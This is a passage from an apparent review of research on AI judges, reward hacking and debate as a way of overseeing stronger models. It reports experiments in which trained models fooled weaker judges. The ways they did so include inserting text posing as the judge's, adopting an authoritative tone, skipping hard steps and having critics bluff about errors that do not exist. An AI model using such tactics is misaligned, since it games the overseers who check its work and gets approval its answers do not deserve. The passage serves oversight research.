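| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 0.65 |
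| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 |

None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judge. The smaller model didn't detectably improve even then, and may have needed longer training. Most of the solutions that fooled the judges were ordinary, fluently written ones with a wrong step.

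The gap in skill between judge and model does not explain how quickly each model passed the 0.5 threshold, because the model facing the larger gap passed it sooner. Wang measured the gap as the judge's skill at telling right solutions from wrong ones minus the model's skill at solving the problems, both on a log-odds scale. The judge with 3 billion parameters was 2.40 ahead of the smaller model, which passed the threshold after about 26 steps. The judge with 7 billion was only 1.49 ahead of the larger model, which took about 90.

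That comparison and a second one like it count against the gap as an explanation for timing. Across all 12 combinations, the evidence is much less clear, because onset did not correlate reliably with either the gap or the judge's skill. However, judges that were better at telling right from wrong were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between skill and depth (95% confidence interval: −0.94 to −0.14). Size was only a rough guide to this skill. Larger judges did better within each family, but among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

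The judge's own ability seems to limit how far the hacking goes, but what starts it remains unsettled. The study never tested a system clearly more capable than its judge. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, and in the other, it solved the problems about as well as the model did. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, computed the results and drafted the paper under his direction, and that he checked the figures himself. Independent replication would be useful.

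*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) notes that a judge's approval rate can exceed a system's true accuracy by at most one minus that accuracy. A system that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points of undeserved approval, whereas one that is right 33% of the time can gain up to 67. Systems can therefore gain the most from exploiting the judge on tasks they can't yet do well.

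### When a critic helps the judge

Early experiments suggested that debate could also make a judge more accurate. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), selecting for more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while selecting for more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar benefit from training debaters rather than selecting them. But the debaters in these experiments could read a passage that the judge couldn't, so part of the benefit may have come from their quoting it.

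In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge everything the debaters had. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, another instance of the stronger model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. They compared debate with open consultancy, which used the same solution but had no critic.

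Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even when most solutions are right.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Each model's success rate alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
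| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. This kind is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the system to produce more like it.

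Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions failed in the last two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge and judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic to read.

A wider capability gap can therefore help or hurt. It gives the critic more to contribute, and debate worked well for Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve few of the puzzles itself. But a judge that falls too far behind can't check what the critic says. A later summary by Elasky and colleagues, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and reports that debate helps once the judge passes a certain level of ability. They call their account of when debate helps a hypothesis, because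 the original study had only five pairings.

They also found that one critique was enough and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. But these critics weren't trained to win and were free to agree with the solution. A critic rewarded for getting solutions rejected has no reason to agree, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects.

### Training the critic as well

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, who did train the critic. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both the proposer and the critic on competition mathematics. The proposer's accuracy rose, and it rose further than without a critic when the judge was weak (an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct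 solutions.

Solutions improved while the judge got worse, which can happen if the proposer still has good reason to be right. For example, a judge that accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one. The incentive disappears when the judge accepts wrong solutions as readily as correct ones, as the weakest judges in Wang's study nearly did. Wells and colleagues regard their accuracy results as preliminary because they ran each protocol only once.

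In a larger test, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read a solution by "Alice" and decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, it also read a short critique by "Bob", played by the same model as Alice. The judge voted eight times, so if six votes went to Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

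In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had started to fall. She learned to insert text written as if it came from the judge or the critic, adopt an authoritative tone, and skip difficult steps. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

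Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% in the baseline. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its two-point gain. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

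Debate's stability may be partly due to slower learning, which would delay hacking but wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The estimated 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is also too high, as Kenton and colleagues admit, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

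### Why the critic needs limits

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

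Instructing Bob to concede did not work as a substitute for a limit. In most runs the researchers told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, whatever his instructions, because he received more reward when Alice lost. Alice also learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since a system with a hidden aim of its own might not give it up as easily as Alice gave up an instruction.

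The judge's ability mattered here too. Hacking began sooner when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to under 50 words. Bob often bluffed about errors that didn't exist, and the judge tended to believe him. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate and brought her accuracy almost back to what it was in debate with the normal judge. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

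In another test, the researchers gave Bob the correct verdicts during training. He soon learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of his verdicts. As the critic, Bob met the first of the conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose, so the obstacle was probably the judge.

When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them did. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a system that learns to exploit a judge's systematic error on a few problems can do the same on many others, which helps explain why exploitation is so persistent.

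It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that untrained critics did no better than the baseline. But they cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by picking the best of many outputs and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimising the critic contributed little.

### From small judges to superhuman systems

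Only the studies by Wen, Ye and Khan included human evaluators. In the others, language models did all the judging, and most of the open models had between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters. We can't assume these results apply to people. For example, Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's verdicts but made a small language model's much worse.

The experiments show that a system doesn't have to be superhuman to hack its judge. In Wang's study, models that failed most school mathematics problems learned to fool judges several times their size. Even the best judge came to accept about half of the smallest model's wrong solutions.

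The experiments provide much less evidence about what happens across a wide capability gap. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems, and the system it was judging started slightly below that level and peaked at 74.7%. Elasky and colleagues studied much wider gaps, and Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight becomes less reliable as the gap grows, but neither group trained a system. None of these studies trained a system against a judge that couldn't solve any of the problems, which is the position people would be in with a superhuman system.

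Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and their system also had similar designs and training data, so human judges might make quite different errors. They add that the comparison may still be apt if developers use each generation of models to judge the next. The gap between judge and system could then stay fairly small at each step, and the results would be directly relevant to the first few steps.

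Almost all of these tasks also had answers that a computer could check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognise in research or questions of value. Wang cites an experiment by Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026) on tasks without checkable answers. Judges that didn't reason before scoring were easy to hack. Systems trained against judges that did reason scored well with a separate, stronger judge, but partly by exploiting that judge too.
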